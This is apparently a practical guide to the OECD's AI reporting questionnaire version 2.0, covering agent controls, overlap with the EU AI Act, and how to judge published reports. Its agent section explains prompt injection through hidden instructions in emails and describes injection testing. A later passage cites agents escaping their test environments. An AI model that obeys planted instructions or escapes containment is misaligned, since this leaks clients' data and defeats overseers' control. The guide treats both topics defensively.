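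Question 29 covers social, economic and environmental research or investment. Version 1 had separate questions on reducing AI's risks in these areas and on increasing its benefits, as the ministry's guide shows. In version 2.0, the OECD asks about "considerations", so a company could describe a project to spread the use of AI at work without mentioning the jobs it might replace. The best answers will cover both risks and benefits. On the environment, a figure for electricity use per 1,000 queries, with the method of calculation, would be more informative than a statement of commitment to sustainability.

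Question 30 concerns teaching people about AI. A product demonstration for potential customers is marketing, even if the audience learns something. A useful answer covers who was taught, how many people there were and what they learned, including about the technology's limits. The legal research firm might report that it taught 80 trainee lawyers to check AI citations, using its own assistant's mistakes as examples.

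For question 31, on projects with public benefits, the firm could write: "Two legal aid centres use our assistant free of charge and ran about 3,000 searches last year. We have not measured whether their clients got better results." "We democratise access to justice" would be a weaker answer. An organisation should also consider whether it would have done the project anyway for profit. The ministry's list of first-round work that supported the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals includes AI for organising logistics and supply chains, which many companies would buy even without those goals.

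Answering "no" truthfully to questions 30 and 31 does a company little harm. Customers choosing a legal research tool are unlikely to reject one because its maker runs no public education programme.

### When "not applicable" is right

An organisation should choose "not applicable" if it does not have the thing a question is about. If it has the thing but takes no action, the accurate answer is "no". Some examples from the second half of the form:

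| Question | "Not applicable" is right if | It hides a gap if |
|---|---|---|
| 18: training data | The organisation has never trained or adjusted a model | It adjusted a supplier's model with its own data |
| 20: usage statistics | It cannot see how customers use its software | It holds usage data but publishes nothing |
| 22: staff training | It is a one-person business | It has staff but no training |
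| 23: incident records | It has no AI in use yet | It has had no reported incidents and has no procedure for recording one |
| 27: labelling | Its AI creates no content and, for example, only sorts invoices | Its AI writes text that carries no mark |

The form makes this harder in places. Questions 16, 18 and 28 have a "not applicable" box but no "no", so an organisation that trains models and reveals nothing about its data should tick "other" and say so. Question 29 has neither "no" nor "other", so an organisation with nothing to report has to tick "not applicable" and can explain why in the comment box at the end of the section.

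The UK government consulted on an AI self-assessment that avoids some of this ambiguity. Several of its questions offer the answers "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any", and a firm that does not train or adjust its own models skips the questions on training data. Similar answer options in the OECD's form would also show whether a practice covers all of a company's products or just one.

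### Using the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics

The downloadable copy has more than 50 fields labelled "Tools used / Metrics used". The OECD wants organisations to list the tools or metrics they currently use from its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, or to submit new ones to the catalogue. A tool is something that helps do a job, such as software that runs a set of test questions. A metric is a measurement, such as the share of cited rulings that are real.

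The Catalogue can also help before an organisation starts writing. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes that Canada's government recommends it to SMEs for finding and assessing AI suppliers. The legal research firm could search it for ways to test whether summaries are accurate, and might find one better than its own.

When several companies name the same tool or metric, readers can ask each company for its result. They cannot do this if a company only writes "We use a public benchmark". An organisation should therefore name the tool or metric, give the version it used and the product it tested, and add the score in the nearest written answer.

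The OECD plans to expand the Catalogue through a call for more open-source tools. The Catalogue is public, so an organisation should submit only what it is willing to share. If the legal research firm published its 200 test questions, its supplier might train a future model on them, which would make the firm's release test worthless. The firm could safely describe its method and keep the questions private.

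The field also appears where few organisations will have anything to enter, such as under the links to privacy policies in 17.A. Organisations can leave it empty there, because naming the same standard in every field would make the useful entries harder to find.

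## Reporting on AI agents

Suppose the legal research firm adds a feature that lets a lawyer select an email from a client and have the assistant search the case law, pick the relevant rulings and save a draft reply in the lawyer's mailbox. The supplier's model and safety tests are the same as before, but the worst possible outcome has changed. The old assistant, which only searched and summarised, could mislead a lawyer, while the new one could put one client's confidential facts into a reply to another. If the firm later lets the assistant send emails too, that reply could go out before any lawyer has read it.

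An agent's risk depends on its model, tools, data and permissions, and on the other systems it can reach. Engineers call the software that connects the model to the rest a harness. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has published guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

Errors also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

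### What counts as an agent

The OECD defines "AI agent" and "agentic AI" in a note to question 14. An AI agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them "with a degree of autonomy". It uses tools as needed to reach a particular goal, and adjusts when its inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that break down tasks, collaborate and pursue complex objectives over extended periods. They work in less predictable settings, with minimal human supervision. The definitions come from *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), an OECD paper that compares the features most often cited in existing definitions.

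Question 14 is broader than the note. It covers "agentic AI systems", which the OECD describes there as systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools". A single agent fits that description, but under the note, agentic AI requires several agents. The legal research firm has only one agent but should still answer "yes", because the controls listed in 14A also apply to a single agent.

Read literally, "use tools" would cover even the firm's old assistant, which searched a database, so a sensible test is whether the software chooses its own next step. The firm can fairly answer "no" if the software runs the same search for every question, but should answer "yes" if it decides where to look and when to search again. Question 14 also covers deployers, so a company whose programmers use a coding agent bought from someone else should answer "yes" even if none of its own products contains an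 agent.

### Where the form covers agents

Four of the form's seven sections contain questions about agents. The table lists these questions, with answers the legal research firm might give.

| Question | What the OECD asks about agents | The firm's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | How the organisation takes agentic AI into account when it assesses severe risks | Any email sent without a lawyer's approval is unacceptable |
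| 2, agents' abilities | Whether it has specific ways to find risks from autonomous action, tool use and planning | Yes: it lists everything the agent can reach and tests it with hostile emails |
| 2, several agents | Whether it assesses risks from agents interacting, and how it monitors them | Box left empty, because its agent deals with no others |
| 7A | How risk management differs between types of AI, where relevant | A separate paragraph on the agent |
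| 11A | Whether its study of possible attacks includes "agentic security" | Yes, if it has worked out how an attacker could misdirect the agent |
| 13 | Whether it has monitoring and emergency controls for agents | Yes: it can cut off the agent's access to every mailbox |
| 14 and 14A | Whether it develops or deploys agents, and which controls it applies | "Yes", with the controls described below |
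| 15A | Whether its public documents cover the monitoring of interactions between agents | Box left empty |
| 19A | Other ways it is open about its agents | A public list of the agent's permissions |
| 26 | Whether it tells users when AI acts on its own or on their behalf | Yes: a notice appears whenever the agent saves a draft |

Only questions 14 and 14A are entirely about agents. The OECD invites organisations to discuss agents in 1A and 7A but does not require it, so a company with hundreds of agents could leave them out of both answers. The firm also needs to correct its earlier answer to 7A, which said that the assistant could not send messages or file documents and so needed no separate procedure for agents. The assistant still cannot do either, but this no longer justifies having no separate procedure.

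Organisations will find it harder to leave the box on several agents empty. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a study of agents that interact across organisations, which the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute. Such interactions create risks that no single organisation can fully see or control. For example, if a law firm connected its own agent to the research assistant, the research firm could record each request but could not see what the law firm's agent did with the answers. The research firm should then tick the box and state that limit in the description.

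### The controls in 14A

The OECD lists four categories of control in 14A, and an organisation ticks each one it applies.

**Limits on what the agent can do** include permissions for each tool, lists of allowed or blocked resources, a closed environment and a restricted scope for each task. They are the most dependable controls when software outside the model enforces them, because an agent without access to a "send" function can't send an email, whatever instructions it receives.

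An agent may need a person's approval for sensitive actions, hand difficult cases to a person, or allow a person to stop it partway through a task. Approval works only if the person has the time and information to judge the action. The ability to stop an agent is of little use when an action takes half a second and cannot be undone.

**Monitoring** means that software or staff look for unusual behaviour while the agent is in use, such as a sudden rise in the number of files it opens. Someone has to be available to respond to the alerts.

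The organisation keeps a log of the agent's actions. Without one, it may be unable to find out which of 20 steps went wrong, though a log doesn't prevent failures by itself.

The options also include "other" and "not currently implemented", the second of which an organisation should tick if it runs agents without any of these controls. An organisation can tick a category even if the control covers only one of its agents. It does not have to say how many agents it has, what they can access or how often a person has stopped one.

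### The legal research firm's answer

The firm could give a complete answer by ticking all four categories and writing nothing more, but a client would learn very little from it. Question 14A has no separate field for a written answer, and in the downloadable copy the comment box for section 2 comes before question 14, where people may well overlook it. The best place for a short explanation is therefore the "other" box.

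The firm ticks limits, human approval and logging. It leaves monitoring empty, because nothing alerts its staff while the agent is working. Under "other", it writes:

> A lawyer on our staff reads the logs of 20 tasks a week. We have no automatic alerts, so we could miss a problem for several days. The agent can search our database of rulings, read the one email the lawyer has selected, and save a draft. It has no access to other messages and cannot fill in an address or send email. The lawyer addresses and sends the email, and can stop the agent at any time. Each task ends after 30 searches. We log every action for six months but do not keep the text of the emails. Before release we hid instructions in 100 test emails, and none of them caused the agent to put confidential text in a draft. We ran this test in Dutch and French but not yet in German.

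The detail about addresses matters because an email from an opposing party could contain hidden instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent could read the whole mailbox and choose the recipient, one such email might be enough to leak a client's file. An agent that can read only one message and has no control over the address has much less to leak and no way to send it to the attacker.

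The 100 test emails are weaker evidence than the limits on access. As with the 200 research questions, a test with no failures doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. Here it could still be about 3%, and attackers will look for wording that gets the agent to fail.

The firm also relies on lawyers to read drafts before sending them. It could count how many drafts they change, but a low figure might mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely. To test whether the approval step works, the firm could put a false citation in a few drafts during its two-week trial, with the client firms' agreement and a warning before anything goes out, and count how many the lawyers catch.

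Because the logs include lawyers' searches, the six months given here must match what the firm writes about keeping searches in 10A.

### What the first reports contain

On 1 December 2026 the OECD published its findings on agents from the first 31 reports on the new form. The reports came from both large developers and much smaller firms.

| Finding | Organisations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 of 31 | 84% |
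| Report specific practices to identify risks from agents' abilities | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Describe how they address agents in lifecycle risk management | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| Assess the whole system as well as the model | 8 of 26 | 31% |

The organisations' use of agents ranged from a few research agents for internal use to thousands of product releases with agentic features. The table counts each organisation once, so the 77% is a share of organisations and doesn't show what share of agents has been assessed.

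The eight organisations in the last row looked at the agent's tools, the data and memory it can access, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and its wider surroundings. Their methods included studying possible attacks on the whole system and reviewing its design and workflow. One of the eight was the micro enterprise quoted earlier on connectors and tools, which also checks what each AI tool "could do without human action". A very small firm can therefore assess a whole system, at least for a few tools.

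The shares shrink down the table partly because of the form's design. Question 2 has a box for practices specific to agents, which is easy to tick, while in 7A organisations have to bring up agents themselves. The form has no direct question about whether they assess the whole system, so the eight must have described doing so in their written answers. Others may also assess the whole system but not have mentioned it, and a company could be counted in the last row because of a few well-chosen sentences.

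Six organisations have agents but reported no specific way of identifying the agents' risks, which is harder to justify. They may rely on their general risk practices, which could be enough for an agent with few permissions. Customers of these organisations should ask how they identify those risks.

### How the interviews compare

For *Agentic AI in organisations*, published in September 2026, the OECD also interviewed people at 25 organisations in 11 countries who build and run agents. According to Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (2026), none of the organisations reported deploying agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for fairly structured tasks where someone can check the results and mistakes are limited or reversible. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, where a person must review or approve the next step.

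No organisation reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, which is not very surprising, since few would tell the OECD that they did. Organisations commonly required human approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data, according to PyTorchKR's *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. In customer support, an agent analysed the enquiry, searched internal documents and drafted a reply, which a member of staff corrected and sent. The legal research firm has the same arrangement.

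The OECD's researchers call the customer support example "human-on-the-loop". Many specialists would call it "human-in-the-loop", because nothing goes out until a person approves it. They would use "human-on-the-loop" when a person watches an agent and can step in. An organisation filling in the form should describe what its staff do rather than rely on either label.

Interviewees also described problems that the counts from the reports do not capture. They lacked good tools for evaluating agents, worried about prompt injection, and found it unclear who is liable when an agent's work involves several organisations. Twenty organisations reported ways of identifying agents' risks, but practitioners doubt that the available tools are good enough. Version 2.0 has no question on liability between organisations, so customers will have to check their contracts for that.

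Some interviewees said agents perform worse in languages other than English. They said agents also cost more to run in those languages, because models split text in many of them into more pieces and suppliers charge by the piece. This gives the legal research firm another reason to run its missing test in German.

At least ten of the 25 interviewed organisations, including Anthropic, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Salesforce, are also among the 31 on the OECD's list, so agreement between the interviews and the reports partly reflects the same companies describing themselves twice. The researchers contacted 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 that agreed in time, nine of them Japanese. According to PyTorchKR, they included only organisations already working on agentic AI and warned that the results are illustrative rather than representative.

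Both sources record what willing organisations said about their controls, which the OECD did not test. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026) points out that AI systems' behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict how they will perform in use, so even a company's own tests may be a poor guide. The article refers to recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the 31 organisations that filed.

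## Reusing evidence prepared for the EU AI Act and other schemes

Most organisations already have some relevant records when they start the form. A model developer that sells in Europe keeps records for the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and even the legal research firm has privacy notices, test results and a contract with its supplier. The OECD says it aligned version 2.0 with other widely used approaches to risk management and with voluntary commitments. How much an organisation can reuse depends mostly on its role, because the EU requires far more paperwork from model developers than from firms that build on their models.

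### How much of the form overlaps with EU rules

The main estimate comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which describes itself in its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, as an independent think tank working to prevent major risks from AI. In June 2026 it compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD blog article by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter dated 30 September 2026, reports that 80% of the form's questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover, and that "58% of these" align strongly or partly.

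The natural reading is that "these" means the questions in the 80%, so the share of all questions that align is 0.80 × 0.58, or about 46%. But the 58% could also refer to the whole form, and the question counts don't settle which reading is right. If CeSIA counted all 74 main questions and sub-questions, both readings are possible, because 34 out of 59 and 43 out of 74 both round to 58%. If it counted only the 31 main questions, the natural reading fails, because the 80% would be 25 questions, and 14 out of 25 is 56% while 15 out of 25 is 60%. Under either reading, a company that follows the EU rules should expect its documents to help with roughly half of the form, not four-fifths.

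It is also unclear what counts as "partial" in the two percentages, and different people could easily classify the same question differently. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that is easier to check. It lists each safety measure in a draft of the EU Code beside companies' existing commitments and practices, so readers can judge each match.

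Ségerie and Salter favour the framework. They call the overlap "good news" for companies and present filing as a chance to show good practice to a wider audience. Their article belongs to an OECD series on the framework, although the OECD attaches a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. Their support doesn't make the figures wrong, but the figures measure shared subject matter rather than hours saved.

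### Three questions that EU documents help to answer

The EU Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

A provider in that smaller group can answer 1A, on when a severe risk becomes unreasonable, from its Safety and Security Framework, which the Code requires before release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that Measure 4.1 calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the provider's models have not yet reached. The provider must also add safety margins, for example for abilities that emerge only after testing, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A summary of the tiers and the safeguards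 attached to each would answer most of 1A. A sentence on the margins would also show how much room for error the provider has allowed.

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, receives a provider's framework without redactions. The OECD publishes whatever the provider submits, so a provider reusing its framework first has to decide what attackers or competitors should not see. Providers that have already published a summary of their framework will have done most of this work.

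Question 9, on copyright, is the closest match. Several of its boxes follow the Code's copyright chapter almost measure by measure:

| Box in question 9 | Matching measure in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Maintain a copyright policy | 1.1 |
| Avoid pirate sites, and do not unlawfully bypass technical protection | 1.2 |
| Respect robots.txt and similar signals | 1.3 |
| Restrict or filter outputs | 1.4 |
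| Give rights holders a contact | 1.5 |
| "Transformative" preparation or "non-consumptive" use of data | None |

A signatory's copyright policy should therefore supply evidence for most of the boxes, and a link to the published summary, if there is one, would let readers check. The form has no box for some of the Code's requirements. Measure 1.4, for example, requires providers to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service, which a provider could report under "other". A policy written for the Code does not support the two legal claims in the last row of the table.

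Question 21, on who is responsible for AI risk, matches the Code less closely. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, providers allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in their Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for doing this. But in 21.A the OECD asks who advises, who decides and who is finally accountable. A "risk owner" might have the power to stop a release, or might only manage the risk until the board decides. The provider therefore has to translate the Code's four responsibilities into the OECD's three, and may find in doing so that nobody has settled who decides.

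Two smaller matches are easy to overlook. Signatories must report serious incidents to regulators by set deadlines, in as little as two days if critical infrastructure is affected, and keep the reports for at least five years. Those deadlines would make good escalation thresholds in 23.A. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test their models in good faith and follow certain rules. This may justify ticking the "safe harbor" box in question 4 if the promise also covers researchers the company did not select.

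### The New Delhi commitments and a question EU documents leave open

A provider could not use its EU documents to answer question 20, which is about publishing statistics on how people use AI. The EU Code's documentation form covers a model's intended uses, training data and energy consumption, but not which occupations use it or for which tasks. A provider that monitors its model after release may hold suitable raw data, but it would still have to anonymise the data, sort them by task or sector, and decide to publish.

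The question comes from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, voluntary promises linked to the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries sent official delegations to the summit, according to CeSIA. The OECD built two of the commitments into version 2.0.

A company can meet Commitment 1, on usage statistics, by publishing the statistics itself or by contributing to international efforts. Question 20 covers both routes but has a single yes-or-no answer, so a company that gives figures to an international project and publishes nothing could reasonably tick "yes". It should explain in 20.A which route it took, so that readers don't look for a publication that doesn't exist.

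The box in question 2 on evaluation across languages and cultures comes from Commitment 2. Participating companies promised to test their models in a selection of languages and cultural contexts, and to work with local groups on tests for under-represented ones. The box combines these two promises. The legal research firm tests its assistant in Dutch, French and German, none of which is under-represented worldwide, and works with no outside group on the tests. It can fairly tick the box if it names the three languages in the space provided, so that readers don't assume it also does what the second promise describes.

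The two questions draw on commitments that some organisations may never have made. Companies that have made these commitments can reuse whatever they publish to honour them.

### What a firm outside the EU Code can reuse

CeSIA's percentages describe the overlap with EU rules as a whole, but few organisations are subject to all of those rules. The legal research firm, for example, provides no general-purpose model, so it has no Safety and Security Framework to summarise. For a firm with few staff to spare, the lack of this document matters more than the overall percentage.

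The firm can still benefit from the Code indirectly. A supplier that has signed it must give companies that build on its model the documentation they need, normally within 14 days of a request. If the firm asks in early December, it should have the documents well before the OECD's January cut-off. They would help it describe the supplier's model accurately. The documents may be confidential, so the firm should check with the supplier before publishing anything from them.

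Its own evidence comes largely from EU data protection law. The privacy notice it gives clients can answer question 17 if it covers prompts and outputs, and its rules on deleting searches belong in 10A. Training records may help with question 22. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but EU lawmakers softened this in 2026, requiring only measures to support that understanding (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A general course on AI would satisfy only part of question 22.

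The firm would have more to reuse if it sold its assistant to courts. The AI Act's high-risk uses include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, with exceptions for some minor tasks. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data and document its accuracy and security, which would help the firm answer 7A, 7B and question 11. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, notes that these duties also include a quality management system and a conformity assessment, and go beyond the assessments that data protection law requires.

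### When the EU rules apply

Many of these documents do not exist yet because the EU postponed some of the rules in 2026. Technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament adopted the agreed amendments on 16 June 2026, and they became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in July.

| EU rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
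| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and other transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

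The date for Annex III comes from Mills, and the date for regulated products comes from the online guide *EU AI Act* (2026). The guide predates final adoption, but Parliament approved what the negotiators had agreed. Dastra, a compliance software company, stresses that lawmakers postponed only the marking duty in Article 50. An organisation that has read about a "delay to the AI Act" might wrongly conclude that it need not yet tell users they are dealing with a chatbot.

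Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix* sorts the Act's articles by type of system and by role, so a company unsure which duties it has can start there. In EU law, the role of "provider" covers both companies that develop models and companies that develop applications, which the OECD's form treats separately. The OECD also defines an SME by number of employees alone, while the EU considers turnover or the balance sheet as well, so a firm with 200 staff and very high sales may be an SME on the form but not under the Act.

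### Why a report does not prove compliance

CeSIA measured how many of the form's questions EU rules cover. It did not measure the share of EU law that the form covers, which is probably much lower. A company could answer all 31 questions well and still lack a conformity assessment that the law requires.

The AI Act's duties also apply to individual models and systems, while a tick on the form may apply to only one of a company's products. A bank that tests one of its five credit-scoring systems could truthfully tick a box on testing while breaking the law by not testing the other four.

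Answering the OECD's general questionnaire can't prove compliance with EU law, since even following the detailed codes the EU designed for its own law doesn't prove it. Following the copyright chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that adherence to a separate EU code for marking AI-generated content will not by itself be conclusive evidence of compliance.

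A report could, however, provide evidence of a breach. Suppose a company answers in question 26 that it has no way of telling customers they are talking to a chatbot. Since August 2026, that answer may be a public admission that it is breaching Article 50. The company's lawyers should check the "no" answers as carefully as the "yes" ones, and the company should fix any problem they find instead of just rewording the answer.

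### NIST, ISO and the OECD's due diligence guidance

Organisations outside the EU are more likely to have documents based on international standards or American guidance. Even in the first round, many of the companies that drew on the AI Act to classify risks also used other frameworks, such as the OECD's AI Principles. Version 2.0 names several sources, and the evidence an organisation has will depend on which ones it used.

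**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework**, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, appears in questions 1, 5A and 25 and in a note to 1A. It groups AI risk work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company whose files follow these headings can use its "govern" material for question 21, "map" for question 1, "measure" for question 2 and "manage" for 7A. NIST does not certify companies under the framework, so the evidence is the company's own records.

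**ISO/IEC 42001**, which appears in questions 1, 5A and 25, was the first AI management standard that organisations could be certified against, according to ISACA's *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*. It requires organisations to plan their controls, carry them out, check the results and make corrections. Records of that cycle would help with the part of 7A on reviews. An outside auditor will have seen some of those records, which makes them stronger evidence than an unchecked policy. But the auditor assesses how the organisation manages AI, so an organisation could pass the audit even if its AI assistant sometimes invents rulings.

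**The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI** appears only in 5A. Due diligence here means looking for and dealing with harm that a business causes or contributes to, including through its suppliers and customers. The guidance draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and on ISO standards for managing risks and security incidents. A company that has followed the guidance should have an assessment of who could be harmed, which would help with questions 1 and 2. It may also have a procedure for putting things right for people it has harmed. Version 2.0 has no question about such procedures, so the company would have to describe its own in a comment box.

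The form's note to 1A also refers to the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which leading developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Question 12 cites ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, which cover disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. A large developer may be able to use one frontier safety policy for the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and 1A. It should keep the same thresholds in all three, because readers can compare the public versions.

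### How the framework compares with the EU Code and the White House accord

Some American developers now have a third set of promises to document. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, so the accord also covers existing systems. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

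These audits could eventually give companies better evidence for the form than their own descriptions. The value of that evidence will depend largely on how independent the auditors are from the companies that hire them, and on whether anyone else can read the findings. A company that files before 15 January will probably have an auditor but no results, so it should say that the audit is planned.

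The EU is also moving towards more outside checks. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the Code a "co-regulatory instrument", meaning that companies and others helped to write it but it is based on duties in the AI Act. Providers that don't sign can show compliance in another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an EU programme that could lead to compulsory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU.

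| | Reporting framework | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the AI Act are law | No |
| Is the result public? | Yes, the OECD publishes every answer | Partly: the AI Office can see the full documents, and the public sees summaries of some | Unclear: the deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal standards |
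| Does anyone outside check it? | Only for eligibility, completeness and working links | Yes, the AI Office can investigate and enforce the Act | Planned, by auditors that the companies hire |

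## Reading a submitted report and judging what it shows

The OECD leaves readers to decide whether a report is believable. By 30 November 2026, it had published 35 reports that used the new form. Organisations filed 31 of them between June and September, and the other four appeared in November.

### Who has reported

The 31 reports came from nine countries, according to the OECD's public list. The table compares them with the 25 reports from 2025.

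| Country | Reports in 2025 | First 31 reports on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India, Romania and South Korea | 1 each | 1 each |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark and Israel | 1 each | 0 |

France, which hosted the launch, went from no reports to the most of any country. Italy and the United Kingdom are now the only G7 countries without a report.

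The new group includes the large-model developers OpenAI and Cohere, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the advertising company Criteo and the French legal research company Jus Mundi. Most of the 31 organizations build or use AI agents, for purposes that the OECD says include customer service, healthcare and online marketplaces. The boxes a company ticked at the top of the form show the role in which it reported, which its name doesn't reveal. Its size may be missing, because that field is optional.

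Anthropic has reported on the new form, and Google almost certainly has too. In the text of the OECD's list, one American entry in the batch published on 2 October has no name. One entry from 2025 also has no name, and it must be Google's, because the OECD named Google among the first-round participants and no other entry fits. Amazon filed in 2025 but not since. Meta and Mistral AI, which both advised on the first form, are not on the list.

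Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 pledges at the launch. Only about 20 of the 31 reports came from organisations named on the OECD's list of pledges, so a little over a third of the organisations that pledged have reported. Dividing 31 by 57 would overstate that share, because the other reports came from organisations that had made no public pledge, as did all four in November. Many of the pledged organisations that haven't reported may still do so before the cut-off on 15 January.

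Sixteen of the 31 had also filed in 2025, counting Google, and 15 were new. Nine of the first 25 participants have not returned, including SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Their reports are all more than a year old, so the OECD could now remove these participants from the HAIP Brand list.

This turnover makes it risky to compare the two rounds. If the same 12 organisations used watermarks in 2025 and now, the share would have fallen from 48% to 39% even though none had stopped. A fairer comparison would use only the 16 organisations that filed both times, and even then the change from essays to tick boxes could explain part of any difference.

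### What the OECD checks before publication

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Secretariat makes three checks and does not "assess or verify the substance of submissions".

| Check | What it should catch | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction | A report from a company based elsewhere | The company may do most of its AI work in another country |
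| It has answered every question | A section that someone forgot | "Not applicable" and one vague sentence both count as answers |
| Its links work | A dead link on the day of the check | The page may not support the claim, or may change a week later |

An organisation could therefore invent a testing programme, link to its own home page and still have its report published. If the Secretariat requests private supporting information, that information might expose an obvious falsehood, but the OECD does not promise to use it to check for falsehoods, and readers would not see it.

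The reports are evidence of what organisations will say in public under their own names. The OECD's analysts are a little generous in an article of 23 November, where they call the reports "evidence of how organisations are translating AI governance commitments into practice". The public statements still have some value. If a company describes a weekly check by a lawyer, its clients know what to ask about and its staff know what they are supposed to be doing, so quite a few people could notice if the check didn't exist.

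For the same reason, a "no" generally deserves more trust than a "yes". A company has little to gain from reporting a gap it doesn't have.

### What ticks and empty boxes mean

Ticks are easy to count, but the counts look more exact than they are because a tick may stand for a mature programme or a single trial. The safest reading is that the organisation says it has used the practice at least once, on at least one product.

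Empty boxes are harder to interpret. The Secretariat checks that an organisation has answered each question, but one tick is enough to answer question 2, which lists 17 practices. The other 16 boxes might be empty because the organisation doesn't use those practices, or because the person filling in the form didn't know about them or didn't read the whole list. An empty box for outside red teaming probably means the organisation doesn't do it. An empty box for "qualitative assessments" is much weaker evidence, since almost every company has asked for an expert's opinion at some point.

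Readers can infer almost nothing from empty boxes in questions 8 and 11, on secure testing and cybersecurity, because organisations may give a general description instead. An organisation with excellent security might therefore tick fewer boxes than one with weaker security.

The same caution applies to any percentage the OECD publishes. With 31 reports, one organisation changes a result by about three percentage points. The organisations also chose to take part, so more reports would not by themselves make the results representative of the industry.

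### Six things to check

The weaknesses that Bogen and colleagues found in the first round of reports make a good checklist for reading the second. Version 2.0 fixed some of them by changing the questions, but companies can still answer evasively.

1. **Scope.** Look for the products or models that each answer covers. Company-wide practices may not apply equally to every product. If a report never names a product, a customer can't assume that any of it applies to the one they are buying.
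2. **Practices in place or planned.** "We test every release" describes a practice, and "we are developing a test" describes a plan. "We are committed to rigorous testing" could mean either. Dates help, particularly the date when something last happened.
3. **Who decides.** Questions 2.A and 21.A should identify a post or committee that can stop a release. "Leadership" is too vague, because nobody can ask leadership why it approved something.
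4. **Numbers.** A useful figure includes what the company measured and how many times. "95% accurate" means little without the number of questions, who wrote them and what counted as correct.
5. **Outside review.** Find out who the reviewers were, who paid them, what they could see and whether they published anything. An outside test of a model, a certificate for a management system and an audit of the report itself are different things.
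6. **Links.** Open each important link and find the passage that supports the claim. It is sensible to save a dated copy.

Even the best-known developers often fall short on several of these points. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades leading companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become fuller, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions. A small firm that names the person responsible and gives a figure may therefore be more specific than a much larger company, though its safeguards may still be weaker.

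Related answers should be read together, because a short answer may rely on an earlier one rather than evade the question. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the first reports referred back to their own earlier answers instead of repeating them. "Not applicable" answers should also be checked against the role given at the top of the form. If a company ticked "model developer", a "not applicable" answer about training data needs an explanation.

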